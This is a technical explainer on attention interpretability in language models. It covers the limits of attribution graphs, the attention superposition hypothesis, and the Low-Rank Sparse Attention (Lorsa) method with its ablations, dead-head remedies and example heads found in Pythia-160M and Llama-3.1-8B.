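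The larger omission is attention. Transcoders work at one position at a time, so every edge between two positions passes through attention heads. Kamath and colleagues note that the graphs don't show which heads carried an edge or why those heads attended where they did.

The first is missing because each edge is a total over all routes. An edge of 1.0 might be the sum of 0.7 through one head, 0.5 through another and −0.2 through a chain of two, but the graph records only the total. Listing the routes quickly becomes impractical. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information crossing five attention layers can pass through any one head or bypass them all at each layer. That gives 13⁵, or about 371,000, combinations, before counting the positions the information could visit.

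The second is missing because the attention weights are fixed. A feature that draws a head's attention to some position, without passing on information itself, gets no edge for doing so. *Circuit Tracing* gives a possible example in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly through attention.

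Sometimes an attribution graph leaves out the whole explanation for an output. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter "B" in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945, the date next to that letter, was correct. *Circuit Tracing* describes the graphs as essentially useless in many such cases, and acknowledges that its treatment of induction could count as a step backwards from earlier methods.

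The Fudan papers of 2024 had already addressed both questions. Ge and colleagues had a dictionary for every attention output, so each edge crossed at most one attention layer. This also let them measure each head's share, as they did in the bracket circuit. The QK rule explained a head's individual scores but not the competition between positions. In the "WebM" example, it revealed the kind of link missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph.

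But the Fudan team had shown this only in GPT-2 Small and a tiny Othello model, and had done little causal testing. They had no experiment like the one in which Haiku answered "Sacramento" after the researchers replaced Texas with California. So in 2025, Anthropic had the better-tested account of what MLP features do in a large model, while the Fudan approach explained more about attention.

Anthropic added its own version of the QK rule in July 2025. *Circuit Tracing* had also warned that studying heads individually could mislead if a behaviour is spread over several of them, and suggested training a sparse substitute for the whole attention layer. The Fudan team published one, Lorsa, about a month after that paper.

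## How does Low-Rank Sparse Attention split up an attention layer?

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) splits an attention layer into thousands of heads. Each head reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction, and only a few heads are active at any token. Zhengfu He and colleagues designed it because they suspected that a model's own attention heads are the wrong units to study, as neurons usually are in an MLP layer.

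### Attention superposition

An attention layer may do many small jobs, such as copying a surname or carrying the topic of a text forward. He et al. call each job an attention unit. Under the attention superposition hypothesis, a unit can be spread over several heads, and one head can carry parts of several units.

Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly of Anthropic showed in January 2024 that this is possible in principle. They generated five random attention units, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, and trained a toy model to reproduce the units' combined output with only two heads. The toy model was given the five patterns, so it did not have to learn where to attend. It learned two mixing numbers for each unit, one per head, and used the same numbers to combine the five patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two.

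If $m_a$ is the pair of numbers for unit $a$, the two heads together produce

$$\sum_{a}\sum_{b}\,(m_a\cdot m_b)\sum_{j} A^{a}_{ij}\,V^{b}x_j$$

Here $A^a$ is the attention pattern of unit $a$ and $V^b$ is the OV matrix of unit $b$. The toy model needs the terms with $a = b$. The others are interference, in which one unit's attention pattern moves another unit's information. Interference would disappear only if the five pairs of numbers were mutually perpendicular, but at most two directions in a plane can be. If the pairs formed a regular pentagon, each unit's pattern would move its own information with a weight of 1, its two neighbours' information with a weight of 0.31, and the other two units' information with a weight of −0.81.

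The trained model arranged the units much like the features in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where five sparse features in a plane form a pentagon. Interference does little harm when units are sparse, because a token that one unit attends to will rarely contain anything that another unit moves. The researchers tended not to see superposition with dense OV matrices.

The toy model had an easier task than a transformer, though, because it could mix the patterns with negative weights. A real head produces its pattern through a softmax, which allows only positive weights. The experiment shows that two heads can store five units, but not that language models use their heads this way.

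### Evidence from real models

There is good evidence that one head often does several jobs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% of them have more than one role. One head in layer 10, for example, both copies numbers and completes web addresses. He and colleagues cite an earlier write-up of this work as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of the heads. But a head with two clear roles can still be interpreted, and the finding that most heads have several roles supports He and colleagues' hypothesis better than their summary does.

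It is harder to establish whether one unit is spread over several heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in *Progress on Attention*, in an 18-layer model with 100,000 features, each of which could use its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended between seemingly unrelated tokens much more often. They considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

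He and colleagues used Lorsa itself to measure the spread. For each Lorsa head trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, they divided the head's output among the layer's original heads and counted how many were needed to account for 90% of it. About half of the Lorsa heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more. (These figures are from the paper's appendix and don't match its main text, which says about 25% are spread over several heads.) The measurement is informative only if Lorsa heads correspond to the model's real attention units, so it can't independently confirm the hypothesis.

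### Why superposition misleads circuit tracing

The Fudan team's OV and QK rules explain attention head by head. This worked well for the "WebM" circuit, where most of the contribution went through one induction head. He et al. note that induction is unusual in being implemented mostly by individual heads.

Consider a feature that responds to "Potter" earlier in the text and depends on two heads. Head A adds to the feature and head B subtracts from it. Both heads read the same amount from "Potter" and "wizard", and nothing relevant from any other token.

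| | Weight on "Potter" | Weight on "wizard" | Weight on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A (adds) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head B (subtracts) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Effect on the feature | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The two heads pick out "Potter" only together. If researchers applied the QK rule to head B, they could correctly explain why it attends to "wizard", which may matter for some other unit, but they would learn nothing about the "Potter" feature. A single head that attended to "Potter" and wrote only to this feature would be more useful.

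### The algorithm

Lorsa receives the same input as the original attention layer and learns to predict the layer's output. The computation for a Lorsa head $h$ at the current position $i$ is as follows.

1. **Queries and keys.** The head multiplies the input at position $i$ by a matrix to get a query, and the inputs at position $i$ and all earlier positions by another matrix to get keys. In Pythia-160M, each query or key is a list of 64 numbers.
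2. **Attention pattern.** It takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of their length and applies a softmax to get the weights $A_{ij}^h$. So far, this is what an ordinary head does.
3. **Value.** It takes the dot product of each input $x_j$ with a single vector $w_v^h$. The result is one number per position, where an ordinary head in Pythia-160M would have 64.
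4. **Activation.** It averages these values using the attention weights, which gives a single number $z_i^h$.
5. **Selection.** The layer compares the activations of all its heads at position $i$, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero.
6. **Output.** It multiplies each remaining activation by that head's output direction $w_o^h$ and adds up the results.

In symbols, with $\mathrm{Attn}(X)_i$ for the original layer's output at position $i$:

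$$z_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h\cdot x_j),\qquad \hat y_i=\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }K} z_i^h\,w_o^h,\qquad \mathcal L=\lVert \hat y_i-\mathrm{Attn}(X)_i\rVert_2^2$$

The loss needs no sparsity penalty because $K$ already fixes the number of active heads.

Suppose a head gives attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens whose values are 2, 0 and 1. The tokens contribute 1.4, 0 and 0.1 to the head's activation, which is their sum, 1.5. These contributions are the head's z pattern, which can differ a lot from its attention pattern. Here, the second token gets twice as much attention as the third but contributes nothing because its value is 0.

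If $K$ is 2 and the four heads have activations of 1.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the layer keeps only the first two. Its output is 1.5 times the first head's output direction plus 0.9 times the second's.

Circuit tracing becomes simpler because each activation depends on one attention pattern. A lower feature with strength $c_k$ and direction $d_k$ at position $j$ contributes

$$A_{ij}^h\,c_k\,(w_v^h\cdot d_k)$$

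For a feature in a sparse autoencoder on the attention output, the same calculation adds up a term like this for every original head, and explaining the feature then means applying the QK rule to each important head separately. Explaining a Lorsa head means applying the rule only once, even if the original model spread the same function over three heads.

This formula doesn't account for the selection step. Because of that step, whether a Lorsa head is active also depends on the other heads, unlike a transcoder feature with a ReLU, which depends only on its own input. In the example, the head with an activation of 0.8 writes nothing, but it would have written 0.8 if either of the top two had been below 0.8.

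### Comparison with sparse autoencoders and transcoders

| | Autoencoder on attention outputs | Transcoder | Lorsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Attention output at one position | MLP input at one position | Attention input at the current and all earlier positions |
| Target | The same attention output | MLP output | Attention output |
| Source of a unit's activation | One direction of the layer's output | One direction of the layer's input | One direction of the input at each position, weighted by attention |

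An autoencoder reconstructs the attention output more accurately than a Lorsa layer of the same size, as expected, since it takes that output as its input. But the autoencoder describes only the result of the computation, so researchers have to go back to the original heads to find out where the information came from.

Lorsa does for an attention layer what a transcoder does for an MLP layer. He et al. liken it to a transcoder that reads several positions and has a separate gate. The vector $w_v^h$ acts as the encoder, and the QK circuit acts as the gate because it determines how much of each position gets through. A transcoder's gate is a simple function of the number its encoder produces, but Lorsa's gate has its own weights and depends on pairs of positions, so it has to be explained separately.

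Jermyn and colleagues had also tried to train a wide substitute for an attention layer, but ran into training problems they could not solve.

### One dimension for the values, many for the queries

In Lorsa, He and colleagues gave each head one value dimension, so it can read only one direction and write only one. They assumed that models represent each feature as a single direction, and so expected each head to connect one feature, or a few, to one other.

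Some attention jobs may naturally need more than one dimension. An induction head can copy almost any word, so Lorsa has to divide its work among many heads, such as one for "you" and another for surnames. Jermyn and colleagues looked for natural widths by grouping features that used the same mixture of heads, since such features attend to the same places and differ only in what they move. The group sizes formed a continuum, although the researchers had expected many small groups for simple associations between two words and a few large groups for copying. They again found no distinct types when they repeated the analysis with autoencoders trained on two layers at once. One dimension is therefore a convenient size for a Lorsa head rather than the natural size of an attention unit.

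He and colleagues would have liked one-dimensional queries and keys too, but reconstruction became much worse. Induction shows why one dimension might not be enough. The head has to match the current word to an earlier position where the previous word was the same, and with one dimension the score is just the product of two numbers. Suppose "Harry" has a query and a key of 1, and "Ron" has a query and a key of 2:

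- The query for "Ron" scores 4 with the key for "Ron" and 2 with the key for "Harry", so it finds the right match.
- The query for "Harry" scores 2 with the key for "Ron" and only 1 with the key for "Harry", so it finds the wrong one.

If a head's queries and keys have only one dimension, every positive query ranks the keys in the same order and every negative query ranks them in reverse, so the head can match at most two words correctly. With many dimensions, each word can have its own direction.

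### Sizes and parameter sharing

He and colleagues trained a Lorsa layer for every attention layer of Pythia-160M and of Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger open model from Meta.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Dimensions of each query and key | 64 | 128 |
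| Lorsa heads sharing query and key weights | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

About 1% of the Lorsa heads are active at a token in Pythia-160M, and about 0.4% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Sharing is what makes these numbers affordable. Let $D$ be the width of the residual stream and $d$ the number of query dimensions. A QK circuit has two matrices with $D \times d$ entries each. If $d$ heads share it, each head's portion is $2D$. Its own value vector and output direction add $D$ each:

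$$\frac{2Dd}{d}+D+D=4D$$

In Pythia-160M, where $D$ is 768 and $d$ is 64, that comes to 3,072 parameters per head. A head with a private QK circuit would need 99,840. Replacing one of the model's 12 attention layers with about 6,000 such heads would take more than 600 million parameters, nearly four times as many as in all of Pythia-160M.

The team chose 96 attention patterns as detailed as the original ones. With the same number of parameters, they could have had thousands of independent but very crude patterns, because a head with its own one-dimensional queries and keys would also need exactly $4D$ parameters.

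The training text for each model was 800 million tokens, split into passages of 256 tokens for Pythia-160M and 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike an autoencoder or transcoder, Lorsa cannot learn from single activations in random order, because each prediction depends on the earlier tokens. The Pythia version also could not learn functions that depend on tokens more than 256 positions back.

The team's 2026 Lorsa layers for Qwen3-1.7B are smaller. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page lists about 16,000 heads in a layer, with 64 active.

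### What the ablations found

He and colleagues varied the design in three ways to see which parts were necessary. They first reduced the number of query and key dimensions in Pythia-160M while keeping the total number of parameters constant, so halving the dimensions allowed twice as many QK circuits. The loss still rose steeply below the original 64 dimensions, for passages of both 256 and 1,024 tokens. The team suggests that the units within each original head need several query and key dimensions. If those units had very simple attention rules, a larger number of simpler circuits should have done at least as well.

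They then varied how many Lorsa heads share a QK circuit. Sharing did little harm until there were fewer circuits than original heads, and below that point the loss rose sharply. This result is little evidence for or against attention superposition, because the same threshold would appear whether each original head did one job or many. The original layer produces its output from 12 attention patterns, and Lorsa could in principle copy all of them with 12 circuits but not with fewer.

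The third test measured how the starting values of the query and key weights affected the FVU, the share of the variance in the attention output that Lorsa failed to reproduce.

| Query and key weights | FVU |
|---|---|
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and frozen | 12.4% |

Lorsa evidently doesn't need the original weights to find attention patterns that work, and it does slightly better with its own patterns than with the original ones.

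### Dead heads and a better starting point

Most Lorsa heads were dead despite the team's efforts to tune the training. A head gets no training signal from tokens where it isn't among the top $K$, so one that starts badly may never improve. Autoencoders on attention outputs had the same problem, but those on MLP outputs and the residual stream had it much less.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same team, linked this to the shape of the data. The team calculated effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of activations really spreads over. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 39% of the attention output's dimensions recovered 99% of the layer's benefit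 to the model's predictions. A feature that starts in a random direction therefore points partly along directions the layer hardly uses.

In dictionaries of 32,768 features for that layer, with 64 active per token, 55% of the attention-output features were dead, compared with 8% of the residual-stream features. Wang and colleagues then initialized the features within the most heavily used directions, which left far fewer of them dead. Initializing them within a random subspace of the same size made training worse. The researchers still regard the causal mechanism as unresolved, but this comparison is good evidence that the starting directions matter.

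To initialize Lorsa, the team divided the new heads equally among the original ones. Each Lorsa head starts with the query and key weights of its original head. It initially reads from a direction that the original head uses heavily, and writes what that head would write in response. In Llama-3.1-8B, this initialization sharply reduced the number of dead heads and improved reconstruction. OpenMOSS's current documentation, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, strongly recommends starting from the original attention weights.

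### Is a group of Lorsa heads just an ordinary head?

Because 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share their query and key weights, one could object that each group is an ordinary attention head with a sparse output. The algebra supports this. If we stack the value vectors of a group into a matrix $W_V$ and its output directions into a matrix $W_O$, and leave out the selection step, the group writes

$$\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

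This is the formula for an ordinary head, so a Lorsa layer for Pythia-160M is equivalent to 96 ordinary heads of the usual size, except that only 64 of their roughly 6,000 value dimensions may be active at each token. He et al. agree that, apart from the sparsity, a group is almost identical to an original head.

In an ordinary head, one can rotate the value dimensions and apply the opposite rotation to the output matrix without changing the head's output. The individual dimensions are therefore arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect them to be meaningful. The sparse selection step removes this freedom, because a rotation would change which activations are largest. Training then favors dimensions that are rarely needed together, as it does in a sparse autoencoder.

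Heads in one group can also do different things despite having the same attention pattern. In the earlier example, the weights were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the values 2, 0 and 1 gave an activation that came almost entirely from the first token. Another head in the group might have values of 0, 3 and 0, so its activation would be 0.6, all from the second token.

He and colleagues defend the word "head" on these grounds. They found that members of a group often have related but distinct functions. Jermyn and colleagues saw something similar without imposing any sharing. Several of their induction features had nearly identical mixtures of heads, so it may be natural for many one-dimensional units to share an attention pattern.

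The Fudan team also mentions groups whose members have no clear relation to one another, and treats this as a further reason to count them as separate heads. It could equally be a sign that the problem remains, because a QK circuit that directs attention for several unrelated jobs has more than one role, like the heads of GPT-2 Small.

They also reply that Lorsa doesn't merely copy the original attention patterns, citing the test with frozen weights. The frozen version is close to what the objection describes, and its error was higher, at 12.4%. But training the patterns removed only about a tenth of that error, so the original patterns with a sparse output achieve most of Lorsa's accuracy. The test also measured only reconstruction, so it doesn't show whether the new patterns separate the attention units better than the old ones.

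The number of QK circuits matters more for that purpose. Lorsa uses eight QK circuits for each original head in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. At that ratio, the two heads of Anthropic's toy model would become sixteen circuits, enough to give each of the five units its own attention pattern. With one circuit per head, there would be only two circuits, so some units would have to share a pattern. The ablation suggests that reconstruction error would do little to reveal this sharing.

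OpenMOSS suggests multiplying the number of QK circuits along with the other dimensions, but allows any number down to the original count. Its sample settings for Qwen3-1.7B use that minimum of 16 QK circuits with 65,536 Lorsa heads, so 4,096 heads share each attention pattern. The objection would be much stronger against those settings than against the 2025 models.

He et al. list the shared QK circuits as a significant limitation and say that independent QK circuits would be crucial for understanding attention patterns in circuit tracing. Each Lorsa head has its own value vectors and output direction, so they explain what that particular head moves. But because the heads in a group share a QK circuit, the explanation of why one head attends to a token covers everything the group uses from that token. In the two-head example above, the QK rule explained head B's attention to "wizard", which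 was irrelevant to the "Potter" feature. A Lorsa head for "Potter" could have the same problem if another head in its group used "wizard".

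## What do Lorsa heads show, and how good is the decomposition?

Groups of Lorsa heads share a QK circuit, so it may not be possible to understand one head without the rest of its group. To interpret individual heads in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues searched 100 million held-out activations for the 16 tokens where each head was most active. They then used the head's z pattern to see which earlier tokens the activation came from.

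### A head for the word "you"

Their most detailed example is a head in layer 5 of Pythia-160M that performs induction for a single word. When "thank" appears again after an earlier "thank you", the head attends from the second "thank" to the earlier "you" and raises the logit of "you". The team trained sparse autoencoders on the attention layer's input and output, then looked for the features most closely related to each part of the head.

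| Part of the head | Related features |
|---|---|
| Query | The current token is X |
| Key | The previous token is X; the current token is "you" |
| Value | The current token is "you" or "your" |
| Output | The next token is "you" |

X stands for any of several words that often come before "you", such as "with", "thank" and "do". For the value and output, the team compared each feature's direction with the direction the head reads or writes. For the query and key, they removed one feature at a time and measured how much the attention pattern changed.

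The table therefore covers what the head moves and why it attends where it does. Anthropic's attribution graphs of March 2025 did not explain the latter. One weakness is that the team ranked the query and key features by their largest effect anywhere in a million tokens, so a feature with a single large effect could outrank one with a small but consistent effect.

The head draws almost equally on two of the layer's original heads, 0 and 7, which fits the hypothesis that an attention unit can be spread over several heads. It is a mild case, though, because both originals are induction heads, and someone studying either one alone would still have found induction. In the earlier "Potter" and "wizard" example, neither head made sense without the other.

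### Finer versions of known heads

To find Lorsa heads for particular tasks, He and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows a change along chosen routes only. They removed a head's output and let the effect travel through the residual stream and the MLP layers, but not through other attention heads. This is a causal test, which the Fudan papers of 2024 mostly lacked. In Pythia-160M it led to Lorsa versions of several heads that other researchers had already described:

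- A successor head in layer 6 attends to the previous number and predicts the next one.
- An acronym head in layer 5 attends to a parenthesis and the words before it, and predicts the abbreviation.
- A copy suppression head in layer 8 attends to a subject mentioned earlier and makes the model less likely to repeat it.
- An attention sink head in layer 10 attends to the marker that opens every text.

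Ordinary heads often put most of their attention on the opening marker when they have no useful information to move. The marker is the same in every text and has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its value for a given Lorsa head is constant. The sink head's activation can therefore vary only with how much it attends to the marker. Separating such heads from the rest lets researchers set them aside when studying what information an attention layer moves.

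Other Lorsa heads are much more specialised. Besides the one for "you", the team lists induction heads for "ve", surnames, abbreviations and Italian text. It also found heads for "public static" in Java code, for Apple and its products, and for years of birth and death. The heads for "you", "ve" and surnames are all in layer 5, which also contains the model's strongest induction head, so Lorsa seems to have divided a general mechanism into narrower ones.

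It is less clear whether Lorsa divided the mechanism in the right places. Three heads in layer 6 have the same label, "abbreviations in parentheses". The label may be too coarse to show how they differ, or Lorsa may have split one function across three heads. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, since a larger dictionary often splits a feature into narrower ones with no sign of where to stop.

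The ICLR 2026 version of the paper adds a previously undescribed kind of head, which He and colleagues call a subtoken induction head because it works with characters rather than whole tokens. In their example, " Marion" is a single token early in a text, and the name later begins again with a separate token "M". An ordinary induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token, but there is no earlier "M" token here. The subtoken head still predicts "arion", so it must use some information about how " Marion" is spelled, which the token's identity alone does not provide.

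### How Llama fetches the numbers in "36+62="

He et al. found a family of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that are active during simple arithmetic. To see what each head responds to, they ran the model on every sum of two numbers below 100 and plotted the head's activation on a 100 × 100 grid. A head that responds to a range of first numbers appears as a band across the grid, and a head that responds to a last digit appears as evenly spaced stripes.

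For "36+62=", six heads bring information about the two numbers to the position of the equals sign.

| Number | Layer | Condition under which the head is active |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 16 | The first number is between 27 and 43 |
| 36 | 16 | The first number ends in 4, 5 or 6 |
| 36 | 16 | The first number ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 15 | The second number is between 55 and 99 |
| 62 | 15 | The second number is between 38 and 63 |
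| 62 | 15 | The second number ends in 2 |

None of these heads represents 36 or 62 on its own, but together they identify both numbers. In the range from 27 to 43, only 34, 35 and 36 end in 4, 5 or 6, and of those only 36 also ends in 6, 7 or 8. For the second number, the two ranges overlap from 55 to 63, and 62 is the only number there that ends in 2.

This shows that the information is available at the equals sign, but not how the model uses it. The heads only fetch the numbers, so something else, probably the later MLP layers, has to produce 98. The conditions are also less precise than they appear in the table. When He and colleagues read the heads' z patterns on ordinary text instead of the grids, they described the first head as responding to numbers "near 30" and the second as responding to numbers ending in 4 or 6, but didn't mention 5. A convincing test would be to suppress the head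 for "ends in 2", activate one for another last digit, and check whether the last digit of the answer changes to match. They report no such experiment.

The same heads behave differently under other operations. The head for "ends in 2" responds to the second number in addition but to the smaller number in subtraction. In multiplication it is active when the second number is 2 or 12, and in division only when it is 2. Another head is inactive in addition and subtraction but responds when the second number in a multiplication is 3, 6, 30 or 60. Outside arithmetic prompts, a head for numbers ending in 4 was highly active on a description of a football team's 4-4-2 formation.

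The main text describes each arithmetic head as fetching numbers by several unrelated heuristics, which is more accurate than the abstract's description of each head as an atomic operation. The main text's account also agrees with earlier studies of individual neurons and with the "bag of heuristics" account of Othello-GPT. But if one head uses several unrelated heuristics, Lorsa has not fully separated them. The team also noticed that autoencoder features use very similar heuristics, so Lorsa's main contribution here is showing which tokens the information came from and which head moved it.

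### Heads that carry a topic forward

In another group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, each head attends from all the later tokens in a sentence back to words on one topic. The topics include presidents, alcohol addiction, medication instructions and terms of service. He et al. call these heads thematic anchors and suggest that they keep the topic available throughout the sentence, so that the model favours words that fit it.

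This is plausible, and it could explain why some autoencoder features stay active over long stretches of text. An autoencoder shows only that a "presidency" feature is active at each token, whereas the z pattern traces the activation back to particular words. The head's function is still a guess, but one could test it by removing the head and checking whether the predicted vocabulary becomes less related to the topic.

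### Can a language model predict what a head does?

All these heads are selected examples, and a layer with thousands of heads will contain some tidy ones by luck. He and colleagues therefore ran a two-stage automated interpretability test on random samples of 100 heads from Pythia-160M, with 100 features from autoencoders of the same size for comparison.

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, reads eight passages in which the head is highly active, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the head responds to.
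2. GPT-4o then gets only the explanation and eight other passages, four with high activations and four chosen at random. It predicts the activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.

The score measures how well the predictions match the real activations, usually as a correlation. Suppose a head has activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6 on five tokens, and GPT-4o predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. GPT-4o found one of the two active tokens, and the correlation is 0.75. A perfect prediction scores 1, and random guesses average about 0.

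The team ran the test on activations and on z patterns in each of 12 layers, for a total of 24 comparisons. In the z-pattern test, GPT-4o has to predict how much each earlier token contributes. For the autoencoders, the team used the corresponding division of a feature's activation among earlier tokens. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 comparisons and the autoencoders in 3, while the other 15 showed no significant difference.

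He and colleagues fairly conclude that the two methods are about equally interpretable. The 6 to 3 result is no reason to prefer Lorsa, because nine coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about half the time. The 15 ties don't prove equality either, since samples of 100 can miss small differences. Parity is still a good result for Lorsa, because imitating the layer's computation is the harder task and might have made its units harder to interpret.

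Scores for both methods fell in the deeper layers, either because the units there have more than one meaning or because GPT-4o, the explainer, is bad at recognising patterns that depend on distant tokens. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

A high score means only that a short description predicts when a head is active or where its activation comes from. The description may not explain why the head attends there, which is uncertain because heads share QK circuits. The test also doesn't check whether the original model contains a matching unit. And because the passages are either strong examples or random ones, the test provides little evidence about moderate activations, where a head that seems to follow a clear pattern when strongly active might respond to something else.

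The abstract also claims that Lorsa is better than autoencoders at circuit discovery. The April 2025 version supports this with examples and the argument that a Lorsa head has only one attention pattern to explain. It doesn't compare circuits found by the two methods on the same task, so the claim is reasonable but untested.

### How the team counted original heads

The "you" head came from two original heads, but about half of all Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M came mainly from one. To trace where each Lorsa head came from, the team wrote each original head's output as a combination of the Lorsa heads' outputs, averaged over more than a million tokens. This gives each Lorsa head a share from every original head, and the shares add up to roughly 1. The number of original heads a Lorsa head came from is the number of shares it takes to pass 90%.

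Suppose a Lorsa head gets shares of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 from four original heads. The first two add up to 0.85, which is below the threshold, so the Lorsa head counts as spread over three. With a threshold of 80%, it would count as spread over two. The proportions therefore depend partly on the threshold. They showed no clear trend from layer to layer.

The paper's main text gives a lower figure than its appendix for the share of Lorsa heads spread over several original heads, and the threshold doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the main text's 25% counts only Lorsa heads that need three or more original heads, since the appendix gives the same proportion for those. The conference version apparently keeps the lower figure. By either figure, a large share of Lorsa heads are pieces of a single original head. For these, Lorsa helps by separating the original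 head's different jobs.

### What Lorsa fails to reproduce

As expected, Lorsa's reconstruction error was higher than an autoencoder's in both Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. He et al. found it more interesting that both methods have trouble with the same layers and tokens. Even the directions of the two methods' errors were correlated on about 10,000 tokens from three layers of Pythia-160M. They call this shared error "dark matter" and suggest that it may consist of extremely rare features, or of dense or nonlinear components that no sparse dictionary can capture.

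A simpler explanation could account for part of the similarity between the two methods' errors. Larger attention outputs tend to leave larger errors whatever the method. Both methods also allow only a fixed number of active units. If an output has 100 components and the limit is 64, both will tend to keep the largest 64 and drop the same small ones, so their errors will point in similar directions even if every component is perfectly interpretable.

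Results from the team's later paper on attention outputs support this. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders with different numbers of active features on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Increasing the number from 40 to 80 lowered the normalised error from 0.36 to 0.28. At least some of the missing variance is therefore ordinary structure that an autoencoder misses when fewer features are active. But an error of 0.28 with 80 active features is still large, so some of the remaining variance may be dark matter.

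The correlation between the errors of Lorsa and autoencoders is a problem for circuit tracing, whatever its cause. If the errors were independent, researchers could use one method to check or complete the other.

### Why so many heads are dead

Wang and colleagues linked the many dead units in Lorsa, and in autoencoders on attention outputs, to the low effective rank of those outputs. The formula for effective rank is

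$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th singular value, which measures how much the activations spread along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If they spread equally along two directions, the effective rank is 2. If they spread three times as much along one as along the other, the effective rank is about 1.75. Attention outputs in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B have an effective rank of about 2,500 in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

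The original heads have enough capacity to fill that space, since each of the 32 heads can write to 128 dimensions and 32 × 128 = 4,096. The ICML 2026 version of the paper attributes the shortfall to different heads writing to many of the same directions. This fits well with attention superposition, because two heads can only build up the same feature if their outputs overlap. It doesn't prove the hypothesis, since unrelated heads could also share directions.

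The team's remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, starts the features within the most heavily used directions. Wang and colleagues compared it with a random start and with an auxiliary loss, a common remedy that trains dead features to rebuild what the active ones missed. They tested autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Layer | Measure | Random start | Auxiliary loss | Active subspace |
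|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Dead features | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 |
| 7 | Normalised error | 0.329 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| 15 | Dead features | 16,144 | 55 | 4 |
| 15 | Normalised error | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| 23 | Dead features | 15,542 | 332 | 27 |
| 23 | Normalised error | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.201 |

The new start nearly eliminated dead features in two of the three layers but reduced the error much less. In layer 15, it revived about half of the dictionary, but the error fell by only 5%. In layer 7, the auxiliary loss left far fewer dead features than the new start but had a higher error. So a revived feature may contribute very little, and the number of dead features is a poor guide to a dictionary's quality. By the same reasoning, Lorsa's dead heads probably matter more because they waste computation than because they cause error.

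In the paper's main result, the share of dead features fell from 87% to below 1% in an autoencoder with a million features. Many features still died at that size with the initialization alone, so the team also needed SparseAdam, a training algorithm that updates a feature only when it is active. The usual algorithm keeps a running average of past updates even for inactive features. When one of them activates, an outdated average can push it too far and switch it off permanently.

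The method also gave little benefit when training began with many active features and reduced the number gradually, apparently because the features drifted out of the useful directions early on. It didn't make the features clearer either. In a blind rating, 31 of 50 features from the new initialization showed a clear pattern with at most a couple of exceptions, compared with 30 of 50 from the random initialization. This fits the method's aim, which was to keep more features alive without making them worse.

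The team applied the method to Lorsa only after the original April 2025 paper, so the "you" head, the arithmetic family and the interpretability scores all come from layers in which most heads were dead. Retrained layers might well contain useful heads that the original layers lacked.

### Connections between heads

In the "WebM" circuit, an induction head used a "previous token was Web" feature, written by an earlier head, to select where to attend. This is called K-composition because the earlier head affects the later head's keys; Q-composition is the same effect on queries. He and colleagues write that their early attempts to find Lorsa heads with Q- or K-composition failed, although they did trace an induction circuit in a two-layer toy model.

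The failure is a little surprising, because the "you" head's keys depend on "previous token is X" features, which some earlier attention layer must have written. Lorsa may split both the earlier and later attention steps too finely. If the earlier step is spread over a separate head for each word X, no single pair of heads has a strong connection, even though the two groups together carry out the whole function. Sharing QK circuits adds to the problem, because a later head's attention pattern is also shaped by up to 63 other heads in Pythia-160M.

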